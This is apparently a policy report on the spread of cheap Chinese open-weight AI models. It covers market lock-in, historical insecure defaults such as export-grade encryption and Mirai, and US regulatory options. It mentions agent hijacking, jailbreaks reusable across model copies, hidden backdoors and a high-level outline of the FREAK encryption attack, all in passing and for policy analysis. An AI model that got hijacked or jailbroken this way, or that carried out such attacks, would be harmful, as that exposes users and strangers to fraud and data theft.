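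OpenRouter's customers can change models unusually easily, and the derivative figures come from people who like to try new ones, so neither group shows how quickly a bank or a tax office would switch. A newcomer can also take the lead more easily in a fast-growing market. If a market grows tenfold in a year, the original customers make up only a tenth of it at the end, so a newcomer can lead even if none of them switch.

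Llama's downloads suggest that something like this happened. The family had about 324 million total downloads when Qwen overtook it in September 2025, and 476 million by March 2026. Those 152 million additional downloads came after Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. Llama also still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives between May 2025 and March 2026, although Meta released few models in that time. Automatic downloads inflate the download totals, but someone has to make and upload each derivative.

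A model family can lose its lead and still have many users on its old defaults. As growth slows, existing users will make up more of the market and be harder for new users to outnumber. The changes of leader since 2023 are good evidence about a young market but may be weaker evidence about a mature one.

Longpre and colleagues found that before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, mostly of small models for analysing text and images. Their share fell sharply after Stable Diffusion, a new kind of model that generated images, drew a large community of new developers to the site. This suggests that even a model family that direct rivals cannot displace could lose its position when the technology changes.

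### Is Qwen's lead different?

Qwen's share of new derivatives is larger than Mistral's or Meta's ever was, and it has lasted longer. Qwen's rise began with version 2.5 in September 2024, and it had at least 40% of new derivatives each month from May 2025 to March 2026. Google, Meta and Mistral all released new models during Qwen's rise, but these did not slow it.

Those failures would be stronger evidence of lock-in if the rival models had been clearly superior. By Lambert and Brand's measures of quality, the best Chinese open-weight models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and stayed ahead. Builders may have chosen Qwen because it was good and came in many sizes. Mistral also lost nearly all of a 57% share in little more than two years, which further weakens the case for lock-in.

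OpenAI's gpt-oss is a better test. By May 2026, the smaller version had 68.3 million downloads, the most of any model between 10 and 50 billion parameters. The most downloaded Qwen model in that range had 37.6 million, even though it had been available for much longer. So Qwen's popularity did not stop a newcomer from passing it. But Lambert and Brand do not name OpenAI among the families that share most of the remaining derivatives. Perhaps people who build on a model switch less easily than people who only run one, because they have scripts and experience to lose.

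Qwen's lead among builders has not given it a similar position in large companies. Databricks reports separate figures for the open-weight models of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and groups all others, including Qwen, under "other". A firm like Lindy has no particular reason to consider how many hobbyists have fine-tuned Qwen when it chooses a model.

Qwen's lead among people who make derivatives is therefore hard, but not impossible, to reverse. It also depends on Alibaba continuing to publish good models for free, so Alibaba could end it more easily than any competitor could. If the company kept its next generation closed, builders would have to choose between an ageing Qwen and a new model family, and existing derivatives would lose value as their base model fell behind.

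### Models, families and norms

Single models are too easy to replace to become locked in, except in products that nobody maintains. A model family is somewhat more likely to become locked in, because teams in Menlo's 2025 survey were far more likely to upgrade within a provider than to switch providers. Even a locked-in family would be easier to improve than the QWERTY keyboard, which couldn't be changed without retraining millions of typists. Alibaba could make the next Qwen harder to jailbreak without its users having to learn anything new.

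A safety norm depends on what safety work is worth to developers. Suppose several developers sell equally good models, and each can earn $50 million a year in profit. Thorough safety testing and fixes would cost each developer $10 million. If 5% of customers refuse to buy without test results, a developer that skips the work saves $10 million and loses $2.5 million in profit. If 60% refuse, it loses $30 million. The work pays for itself only when more than 20% of customers insist on test results.

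Whether customers insist on published results depends in turn on how many developers publish them. If only one of the ten does, a customer who demands results must give up the other nine, perhaps including the cheapest, and few will do that. If nine publish, a customer loses almost nothing by refusing to buy from the tenth. Either situation can therefore sustain itself. When few publish, a developer that replaces another faces the same customers and has the same reason not to publish, so all ten could be replaced without any improvement in safety.

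The QWERTY keyboard layout survived because typists were used to it, even as typewriters wore out and better mechanisms replaced the one that had jammed. For AI models, the habits that matter are those of buyers. If a company uses a fixed list of tests for every candidate model, and the list doesn't cover hijacking, the company won't test future models for it either.

Developers also copy each other, which spreads practices between model families. Luong notes that DeepSeek's R1 helped popularise two techniques that are now standard in leading models. The first uses only part of a very large model for each token, which saves money. The second has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, which improves results. Developers can copy a method for resisting jailbreaks just as easily, but they have much less reason to if their customers never ask about jailbreaks.

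Political defaults could also persist when firms switch developers. After Meta's fall, the leading open-weight models on OpenRouter came from a changing group of Chinese companies, and by January 2026 Chinese models had 72.7% of the open-weight tokens. If a firm moves from DeepSeek to Kimi to GLM, its assistant's refusals of dangerous requests may change a good deal each time, but its answers about Taiwan may hardly change because all three developers have to satisfy the same regulators.

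These arguments show how a norm of weak safety work could last, but they don't show that one has formed. Nobody has measured over several years how many buyers ask for safety results or how many developers lose sales because they have none. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 suggests that expectations can still change. They could also change quickly. In the example above, new expectations only have to spread from 5% of customers to a little over 20%, and one expensive, well-publicised attack might be enough to cause that.

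### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights remain available even if the market abandons it. A downloaded copy is complete and runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't revoke access or shut it down remotely. If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 from Hugging Face, every host and private user who had downloaded it would still have the file and could upload it again. Its derivatives would also still be online under other names.

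A government could forbid hosts from offering a model, and most large companies would obey. That would greatly reduce ordinary use, but it would not remove the copies on private machines or on servers in other countries.

Old models also stay in use when nobody has chosen to keep them. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software still automatically downloads models from before 2023. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M for its own tests. Such a copy is harmless if nobody talks to it, but a customer service system neglected in the same way would expose the public to old safety defaults.

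How much it matters that a lead in adoption is hard to reverse depends on which safety default is involved. An attacker can hijack an agent only if someone is still running it, so replacing a vulnerable model solves that problem wherever the model is replaced. But criminals can still use the old weights after a safer successor is released.

Some of this danger fades with time. GLM-5.3 can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but that skill becomes less useful as people update their browsers. Its ability to write convincing fake bank emails will remain dangerous for much longer, because software updates don't make the pensioners who receive them harder to deceive.

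## What earlier contests over standards and insecure defaults show

Cheap AI models could spread weak protections around the world, as earlier products have. American software spread weak encryption in the 1990s, and inexpensive cameras spread weak passwords in the 2010s. Both weaknesses lasted for years after experts knew about them. How hard they were to remove depended mostly on who could change the product and whether its users had noticed any harm.

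### What wins a standards war

Shapiro and Varian (1999), in *The art of standards wars*, define a standards war as a battle for market dominance between incompatible technologies. They found these battles fiercest where customers care a great deal about compatibility. In his lecture slides *Standards wars*, Varian (1998) lists seven assets that help a company win: an existing user base, intellectual property, the ability to innovate, an early start, manufacturing, strong complementary products and a good name.

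A company can get the first asset on the list by selling cheaply at the start, because this can build up its users before rivals build up theirs. Low price is not itself on the list. Varian warns in his slides that rapid technical progress can undo an early lead won through low prices.

The contest between two home video formats shows that an early lead may not last. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975, a year before VHS from the smaller Japanese company JVC, and took 58% of the market over the first three years. VHS overtook it in 1978. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) found that basic models cost about the same in both formats, and that neither kept an advantage in features or picture quality for long.

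JVC won mainly by finding partners. It built recorders for other companies to sell under their own names, which Sony refused to do, and it let partners help improve the design. When Hitachi asked for a Betamax licence in 1975, Sony turned it down. The American company RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, so JVC's parent, Matsushita, put 70 engineers on the problem and within two months had doubled the playing time to four hours. By 1978 the VHS group had about two-thirds of Japan's production capacity. Video shops later began to favour VHS tapes, and this eliminated Betamax, which might otherwise have survived in second place.

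Even then, VHS's lead may never have become irreversible. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated other ways the American market could have developed and found no level of adoption beyond which the outcome could not be reversed.

Like JVC, Chinese developers let other companies sell their product. But software written for one AI model can usually call another after a small change, whereas a VHS tape doesn't fit a Betamax machine. By Shapiro and Varian's definition, then, DeepSeek and Anthropic are hardly fighting a standards war.

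The browser contest of the late 1990s is a better match. Varian describes it as having low switching costs and small network effects. Microsoft gave its browser away, took most of the market from Netscape, and years later lost it to Google's Chrome. Evidently, a company can win such a market quickly through price and early volume and still lose it later.

### Export-grade encryption

Until 1996 the US government classed encryption products as munitions. It wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreigners whose messages it might need to read, and it usually refused export licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how Microsoft, Lotus and other large companies responded by making a weaker version for foreign customers. Many smaller companies couldn't afford two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans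 as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* gives the same reason for the sale of weak encryption to Americans.

Netscape's engineers had to allow for both strong and weak encryption when they designed SSL, the system that protected web traffic and later became TLS. Before a browser and a website exchange anything secret, they select a method that both support. An American browser could therefore use strong encryption with an American site, while a foreign browser could still connect using weak encryption.

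The government lifted nearly all the controls in January 2000, but nobody had to remove the weak option, and removing it might have cut off someone with an old browser. Some software even added support for it later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that Apache, a popular program for running websites, added a built-in value for weak encryption in 2005.

Security experts knew about this and mostly didn't worry, because modern browsers never asked for weak encryption. In March 2015 a group of researchers announced an attack called FREAK that got round this. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, explains the steps:

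1. A browser asks a website for normal encryption.
2. An attacker who controls the connection, for example in a café, changes the request to ask for the export-grade kind.
3. The website sends back a weak 512-bit key.
4. Because of a bug in Apple's software and in the widely used OpenSSL library, the browser accepts a key it never asked for.
5. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter everything that passes.

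Breaking one key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Attackers could still target live connections because many websites kept the same weak key until someone restarted the server, so a key broken once could be used on every later visitor. Of 14 million websites with certificates that browsers trusted, 36.7% still supported the weak keys. They included the sites of the White House and the National Security Agency, which had originally wanted the weak encryption.

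A second attack, Logjam, followed two months later. It exploited a flaw in TLS itself and worked on 8.4% of the most popular secure websites. Adrian and colleagues found that 92% of these sites used one of just two standard numbers in their weak encryption, most often the one built into Apache. After a week of preparation for one such number, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. Because so many sites shared a default, an attacker could prepare once and reuse the work against every site with the same number. Jailbreaks can be reused in a similar way, since one that works on a model will usually work on every unprotected copy of it.

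David Adrian, one of the researchers, told Threatpost (2016) that probably nobody had exploited the flaws, except perhaps governments in the case of FREAK. The measurable harm came from the export rules. A 1998 study projected that they would cost American companies $35 billion to $95 billion in sales over five years, but the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* warns that lost sales usually overstate the loss to the economy.

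The weakness was neglected for 15 years, but once people knew about it, they fixed it in less than 18 months. Browser makers began to reject short keys, and the large networks that deliver web pages for other companies, such as Akamai, switched off the weak option for all their customers. Most sites only had to change their settings. Threatpost reports that the share of servers supporting weak RSA keys had fallen from 37% to single digits by August 2016.

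Old equipment was harder to deal with. *DROWN*, a 2016 paper, described an attack that uses a server still running an obsolete version of SSL to read traffic protected by modern TLS. The attack threatened 33% of secure web servers, because many companies used the same key on old and new machines. Within months the figure had halved, but each remaining company had to track down a forgotten server. A firm that replaces its main AI model could have a similar problem if an old agent still has access to the same mailboxes.

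The companies that deliver web pages can spread a strong default just as fast. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread of a new encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. By November 2025, about 15 months after the US standard for it came out, the method was the default on 47% of the websites tracked. TLS 1.2, an earlier improvement, took nearly five years to reach 15%. Two companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, accounted for nearly 70% of the new method's use, so most of the websites using it got it without their owners doing anything.

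Outside the big platforms, adoption remained low, although free software that supported the method had been available for about a year. Government websites lagged too, even though official plans gave them priority. Sites that adopted the new method didn't necessarily fix old weaknesses. Among sites run by the large providers, 18% of those with the new method still accepted connections using TLS versions from the 1990s and 2000s, compared with 15% of similar sites without it.

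### Cameras with the same password

A manufacturer of internet-connected cameras saves a little money and avoids many support calls by giving every unit the same password, so that the camera works as soon as the buyer plugs it in. In 2016 a program called Mirai exploited such passwords by searching the internet for devices and trying about 60 common combinations of factory username and password. Each infected device then helped search for more. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) puts the peak at about 600,000 infected devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers.

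The people who controlled Mirai used these devices to flood websites with traffic. In September 2016 they knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website offline for days. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and Reddit unreachable for many Americans.

The camera owners had little reason to care, because their cameras still worked and the attack on Krebs cost them little. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later estimated that each owner lost about $13.50 in electricity and internet use. Most of the harm fell on people who had no part in choosing the cameras, much as a fraudster's victims have no say in which model a firm puts into its assistant.

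Restarting an infected device removed Mirai from its memory, but the device could be reinfected within minutes. Some owners couldn't prevent this, because the maker had fixed the password in the software and provided no way to change it. Hangzhou Xiongmai, a Chinese company whose parts were in many brands of camera, announced a recall of some products in the United States. Buyers of other companies' cameras often didn't know that Xiongmai had made the parts inside, just as Cursor's customers didn't at first know they were using Kimi.

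Three men pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, but the attacks didn't end, because one of them had already published the code and other criminals went on using and adapting it.

Britain tried voluntary guidelines in 2018, passed a law in 2022 and began to enforce it on 29 April 2024, seven and a half years after the attack on Dyn. Every consumer device must now have its own password or let the buyer set one. Importers and retailers share responsibility with the manufacturer, which matters when the manufacturer is abroad and hard to fine. Penalties can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

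Giving each camera its own password costs a manufacturer very little. Manufacturers still took a long time to do it because buyers weren't asking for it and a company that did it anyway gained nothing. The law applies only to new sales, so a camera from 2015 with a fixed password stays vulnerable until its owner throws it away.

### Huawei and ZTE in rural America

Small phone companies in the rural United States bought network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE largely because it was cheap. Press reports commonly put Huawei's prices 20% to 30% below its European competitors' prices. Large American carriers mostly avoided both companies under pressure from the US government, but Huawei sold enough elsewhere to become the world's biggest supplier.

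American officials feared that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy on calls or shut networks down, but they published little evidence that this had happened. British inspectors, who had access to Huawei's software, reported serious and systematic defects in 2019, which they attributed to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. The complaint that the equipment was poorly protected against any attacker was therefore separate from the complaint that its supplier answered to a foreign government. People make both complaints about Chinese AI models, and evidence for one does not support the other.

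In March 2020 Congress passed a law to pay small carriers for removing and replacing the equipment, a programme usually known as "rip and replace". The cost grew at every stage:

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Congress authorises a programme | $1 billion |
| December 2020 | Congress provides the money | $1.9 billion |
| July 2022 | The regulator approves carriers' cost estimates | $4.98 billion |
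| December 2024 | Congress covers the shortfall | $3.08 billion more |

For more than two years, carriers could count on only about 40 cents for each dollar of approved costs. Many asked for extensions and kept the Chinese equipment running, and some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks and gave its carriers until the end of 2027 to do so.

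Suppose a carrier paid $7 million for equipment that would have cost $10 million from a European supplier. If it later has to replace that equipment with the European version, the country has spent $17 million on a $10 million network. But if the government pays for the replacement, the carrier keeps its $3 million saving. A firm that expected the same treatment for AI models would have even less reason to consider such risks when buying one.

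### When a strict rule spreads

Export-grade encryption spread because companies didn't want to make two versions of a product. The same reluctance can also spread strict rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect because her main examples are European Union rules that companies follow worldwide. For instance, when the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights under it to customers everywhere.

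*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2020) gives five conditions for one market's rules to spread to others. The market must be so large that companies won't abandon it. Its regulators must have the skill and power to enforce the rules, and must choose strict ones. The rules must cover something that can't easily move to another country, such as consumers rather than investors' money. Finally, it must be impractical or too expensive for companies to comply in only one market. When that last condition fails, companies can limit the changes to the market that requires them. Apple could easily tell which iPhones were in the EU, so it first allowed rival app stores only there.

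The threat of losing a large market is weaker against a developer that gives its model weights away. The EU has about 450 million people, but DeepSeek earns nothing when a German company downloads its model and runs it privately. If the EU banned the download, DeepSeek would lose some prestige and perhaps some future customers. A developer that sells access, or charges hosts as Moonshot wants to, would lose more from a ban.

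Open weights make enforcement easier in one way, because regulators can download a model and test it without asking for permission, which they can't do with Claude. But they may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no staff or property in Europe. The EU has shown it is willing to regulate by imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models, though many that release their weights have lighter duties.

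AI users are about as immobile as Bradford's theory requires. Neither a hospital in Lyon nor its patients can move to avoid a rule about the AI the hospital uses. This makes hospitals and the hosts that serve them much easier to regulate than a model file that anyone can copy from a server in another country.

Whether the condition about separate versions holds depends on whether a safeguard is trained into the model or added by the host. Training a second version of a large model is expensive, so a developer that had to train its model to resist jailbreaks for Europe would probably release the same weights everywhere. But a host can switch a filter on for customers in Frankfurt and leave it off for customers in Virginia. Developers can also exclude a region through the licence, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld the right to use some of its Llama models from companies based in the EU.

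China's domestic content standard has already spread abroad through model weights, without China needing to pass a law about AI assistants in other countries. Foreigners who download a Chinese model also get its political limits.

Open-weight models fit Bradford's theory poorly because others can modify them. A carmaker that meets a European standard sells a car that meets it everywhere, and few drivers modify the car. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model, as Perplexity did with R1. A strict European rule could therefore change a model's safety defaults, but it couldn't guarantee how any particular copy behaves.

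### Which case is closest

The table compares the three weak protections with open-weight AI models.

| | Cost of replacement | Compatibility | Visibility of harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-grade encryption | Usually a change of settings | High, since each side can use several methods | Almost none for 15 years | Websites and browser makers can both fix it |
| Default passwords | Often a new device | High, since any camera can join the internet | Clear to the victims, not to the owners | Impossible on some devices |
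| Huawei and ZTE equipment | About $40 million per approved application | Low, since parts from rival suppliers often don't work together | Little public evidence of any | The supplier can send updates, but customers must trust it |
| Open-weight AI models | About $10,000 for Lindy to adapt its prompts | High, since most hosts accept the same kind of request | Clear after a hijacking, low for missing political facts | The firm must install a new model or add outside controls |

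Export-grade encryption is the closest precedent for a weak AI safety default. It was a software default that honest users never noticed, it was easy to replace, and it survived mainly because nobody had a reason to look for it. Most users got the software through a few companies, and when those companies changed their settings, millions of websites became more secure at once. Azure, Fireworks and the other large hosts are in a similar position with AI models, so they could end a weak default quickly.

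The comparison fails in some important ways. Cryptographers agreed that 512-bit keys were too short, but there is no such agreement on which requests a model should refuse. Researchers could check millions of websites from outside with a simple scan, while testing a model for hijacking means building a realistic inbox and trying many attacks on it. Websites also lost almost nothing by dropping weak encryption, whereas some security teams choose a model because it will write exploits. Browser makers could force websites to upgrade by refusing to connect to those with weak keys, and no company has that kind of power over every product that uses AI.

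Encryption is a poor guide to deliberate misuse for another reason. An attacker could exploit a weak key only while a website still accepted it, but criminals can keep using old model weights. Mirai is a closer comparison, because criminals still had its published code after its creators were arrested. Mirai is less useful for predicting what firms will do, because hijacked cameras mostly hurt strangers. A hijacked AI assistant may leak its owner's passwords, which gives the owner a reason to replace it.

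Press coverage makes the Huawei case look most like the AI one, since both involve cheap Chinese technology, worried officials and reluctant buyers. The case explains well why small firms buy on price and why governments act late, but it makes switching suppliers look much harder than it would be with AI models. A carrier has to send crews to its towers to replace Huawei equipment, while Lindy replaced its main model in a few weeks. Huawei may also need access to its equipment to maintain it, whereas DeepSeek has no connection to a copy of its model on someone else's server.

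## Rules for buying, hosting and importing models

A government that wants Lindy's assistant to behave more safely has little power over DeepSeek, which is in China and earns nothing from Lindy. It can more easily make demands of Lindy, or of any host that does business in its territory. It could refuse to buy from companies that don't meet a safety standard, require companies to test or label their models, make them pay for harm, or ban certain models. By early December 2026, the United States had discussed most of these measures for Chinese models but adopted very few.

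### Government contracts

A government can set conditions on the models it buys without passing a law that binds everyone. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government. According to NIST, the agreement supports testing during procurement for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies use AI. The tests will change which models agencies use only if a bad result rules a model out.

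Some check on the use of AI models is overdue. According to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026), a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

NIST can't make its guidelines binding, but other agencies can by writing them into contracts. The former State Department official who wrote for Just Security gives the example of SP 800-171, NIST's guidelines for protecting sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' computers. NIST published them in 2015, and the Defense Department gave its suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. For years most suppliers assessed their own compliance, and the department began phasing in formal certification only in November 2025. He expects a model-testing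 standard to follow the same path, with cloud companies and large customers adopting it first. If that also took ten years, companies would release many generations of models in the meantime.

A July 2025 executive order already directs US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A model that leaves out the Tiananmen massacre should fail that test, but the order does not address agent hijacking. The European Union has published template clauses that public bodies can choose to include in AI contracts.

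Some members of Congress would rather ban Chinese models from government work than test them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would keep the models of ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, out of the Defense Department.

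Section 1651 also covers models that derive substantially from the banned ones through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Without such a clause, a supplier could rename Qwen and sell it. But the clause would presumably also ban Microsoft's retrained version of R1, which produced less harmful content than the original. It would be hard to apply to Inkling, an American model whose developer used Kimi to generate some early training data. The department would have to decide how much training data from Kimi makes a model substantially derived from it, and would depend on suppliers to disclose that they had used any.

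Government demand alone probably could not change what private buyers do. In the earlier example of developers with $50 million in yearly profit, safety testing paid for itself once more than 20% of customers insisted on results. Federal purchases make up about 6% of the US economy, and if the government's share of AI purchases is similar, it is far below that threshold.

Contract conditions affect more purchases when suppliers must meet them too, and the Defense Department has more than 200,000 supplier companies. If suppliers accounting for another 15% of AI purchases used approved models for all their work, the total would pass 20%. But suppliers may use approved models only for government work, because a gateway can easily send that work to an approved model and everything else to the cheapest one. These rules also put more pressure on American developers and hosts than on Z.ai, which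 has no federal sales to lose.

### Tests that several governments accept

Few governments can test every new model themselves, so sharing the work makes sense. The United States and Britain published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it. It was the first Chinese model that Britain's institute had assessed on its own, according to Just Security. The two countries and eight others already exchange testing methods through an international network. The former official wants close partners to run joint tests regularly, partly because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the results as American protectionism.

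Quick testing is useful only if the results are published. The same official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department withheld the results for months. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing programme, including regular tests of Chinese models.

A shared standard would have to specify whether testers examine the weights alone or the finished product, because a model could fail on its own but pass as part of a product. The test attacks would also have to change often, because developers can train a model to resist any fixed set.

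The former official predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing a standard covering jailbreaks, hijacking, hidden backdoors and political bias. That may be true of the standard as a whole, but GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks suggests that the best Chinese models could pass parts of it.

American open-weight models may get less official testing than closed ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American coverage, describes a White House framework under which developers voluntarily submit models for testing before release. The framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight ones, at least at first. So a firm that switches from Qwen to an American open-weight model can't assume the government has tested the replacement.

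### Labels

The Trump administration has considered making US companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, AsiaOne reports. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan by 20 November, but it wasn't clear whether it had much support.

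Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service, would be one of the companies affected. A guest who read the notice would learn where the model came from, but not whether a stranger could trick it into revealing her address. The former official argues in Just Security that such labels mean nothing without public test results. A label based only on nationality would also warn customers about GLM-5.2 but not about Grok, the American model that came last on both Stanford tests.

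Naming the model family isn't enough either. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" its copy of Qwen for safety, accuracy and neutrality, so its version may behave quite differently from Airbnb's. A useful label would name the exact version, mention any retraining and link to tests of the product as sold.

Business customers would get more from an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product and the models they were built from. Two US House committees recommended one in November 2026. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees found the public learned of Kimi's role in Cursor's Composer 2 only after an independent developer identified it. With such a list, Cursor's customers could have looked up Kimi's test results and asked whether Cursor had repeated the tests after retraining.

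Such lists would be most valuable after someone discovers a serious flaw in a popular model, because firms could then find every product that contains the model. They would fail if suppliers left models out and nobody checked. Keeping the lists current would also take work. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each.

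### Duties on hosts and deployers

A government could require hosts to run standard jailbreak and hijacking tests before listing a model, publish the results, and turn on suitable filters by default. Lindy's customers would then get some protection even if Lindy did nothing, much as many websites gained better encryption from Cloudflare and Fastly. China already regulates AI mainly through the companies that offer services to the public. No US federal law requires hosts to test models before offering them.

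This approach works best where a few large hosts serve many deployers. It wouldn't reach a bank that runs DeepSeek on its own servers. A small host abroad could also attract customers by skipping the tests and charging less. Computing for a basic test costs very little, but a host also needs staff to review the results and answer to regulators, which is harder for a small company. If a law required a full review of every model that customers upload after fine-tuning, some hosts would probably stop accepting them.

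Filters would also hinder some legitimate work. Security teams have chosen GLM-5.2 because American models refused to help them, so hosts would need a way to verify these customers and relax the filters for them.

Liability could make deployers care about harm to strangers. In the earlier example, a safer model left a firm $40,000 a year worse off but saved strangers $200,000. If the firm had to pay more than a fifth of the strangers' losses, the safer model would be cheaper for the firm.

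The European Union's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that builds a free component into something it sells is responsible for defects in the result. However, people can claim only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for stolen money alone. Pensioners who lose their savings to a fake bank email could not use the law to recover them, and they would seldom know which model wrote the email.

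Insurers could charge firms each year for the risk of a future hijacking. In the earlier example of a $500,000 hijacking loss, cover should cost $2,500 a year with the stronger model and $30,000 with the weaker one, before the insurer adds its own costs and profit. Even a firm that had never tested for hijacking would see the difference in its premium.

But the insurer would need reliable test results for both models, and many insurers are wary of AI in general. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI.

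### What the DeepSeek bans did

In early 2025, several governments, including those of Australia, Taiwan and Texas, banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Such bans are legally simple because an employer can decide what its staff install. Officials worried mainly that the app sent data to servers in China. The bans were unlikely to affect a firm like Lindy, which runs DeepSeek's weights through another company.

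Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much these bans reduced DeepSeek's use. The bans did not stop its use from growing elsewhere, since a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter in November 2026.

South Korea offers the clearest evidence that such rules have an effect. Its privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended in February 2025, DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned in April. The suspension worked because DeepSeek wanted to offer its own service to Koreans. Several Korean ministries had also blocked DeepSeek on their computers, but those blocks could not stop criminals from using the model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing public reports, says an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of the country's largest banks in autumn 2026.

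### The power used against Kaspersky and Chinese cars

The US Commerce Department can prohibit or attach conditions to dealings in technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries, through its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme. In June 2024 it banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. According to Just Security, the department reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services and that antivirus software has privileged access to users' computers, regardless of how well the product worked.

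Commerce could ban individual AI developers in the same way, or it could follow its January 2025 rule on connected cars, which covers certain technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. That rule takes effect in stages, starting with software in model year 2027 cars. The former official would use test results to decide which models and uses to restrict. Commerce might also let American hosts offer Kimi if they monitor and filter it. But the power covers only foreign adversaries' technology, so Commerce couldn't use it to set a safety standard for American models with the same faults.

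The Kaspersky ban was effective partly because it stopped updates, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without them. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model needs no updates. Kaspersky's software also regularly contacted the company, while the weights on Atlas Cloud's machines send nothing to China, so the security argument for a ban is weaker.

Courts might block a ban on importing weights. The programme rests on an emergency-powers law that doesn't let the president restrict the import of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok. It is still unclear whether a file of weights counts as informational material.

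Another option is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that Americans can't supply with certain technology without a licence. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), based on an Axios report, reports that officials considered adding several Chinese AI developers in 2025, and suggests that this would in effect block American access to their technology. But Coinbase has experimented with making GLM 5.2 a default for its engineers, even though the model's developer, Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025. The list restricts what Americans send to Z.ai, and they can download the model's weights without sending the company anything.

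AsiaOne reports that by 20 November, US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies over their models. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) covers the latest stage of the defence bill.

| US measure | Whom it would bind | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and indirectly their software suppliers | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
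| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | The Defense Department | Through committee by mid-October, not yet law |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | US companies | Under discussion in November |
| ICTS ban or conditions | US hosts and deployers | No rule for AI models |
| Entity List for more AI developers | Americans who supply them | No listing over distillation by mid-October |

### The dispute over restrictions

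The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China argued for restrictions in a joint report in November. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's equipment and with drones from the Chinese company DJI, both of which were cheap and good enough to spread before Washington acted. They consider models harder to trace than those products, because anyone can download a model, rename it and build it into another product. They also expect the terms to get worse once customers depend on the models. Moonshot already requires large hosts to sign separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

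Mark Montgomery, a security expert at a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security and safety "in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

The committees' own evidence doesn't fully support the comparison with Huawei. Prokerala reports that DoorDash told the committees it could take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. The restrictions the committees recommend are also fairly narrow. They want Chinese models out of federal contract work and the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want systematic testing and an American alternative that businesses can download.

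In late July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, and none of the signatories sells access to a leading closed model (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). The signatories include chipmakers, cloud operators and investors, many of whom profit when companies run free models on rented or purchased machines. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain customers if Washington banned Chinese open-weight models. The list of signatories is therefore better evidence of who profits than of which side is right. The letter doesn't mention China, according to Just Security, and its general defence of open weights doesn't settle whether hosts should test Chinese models.

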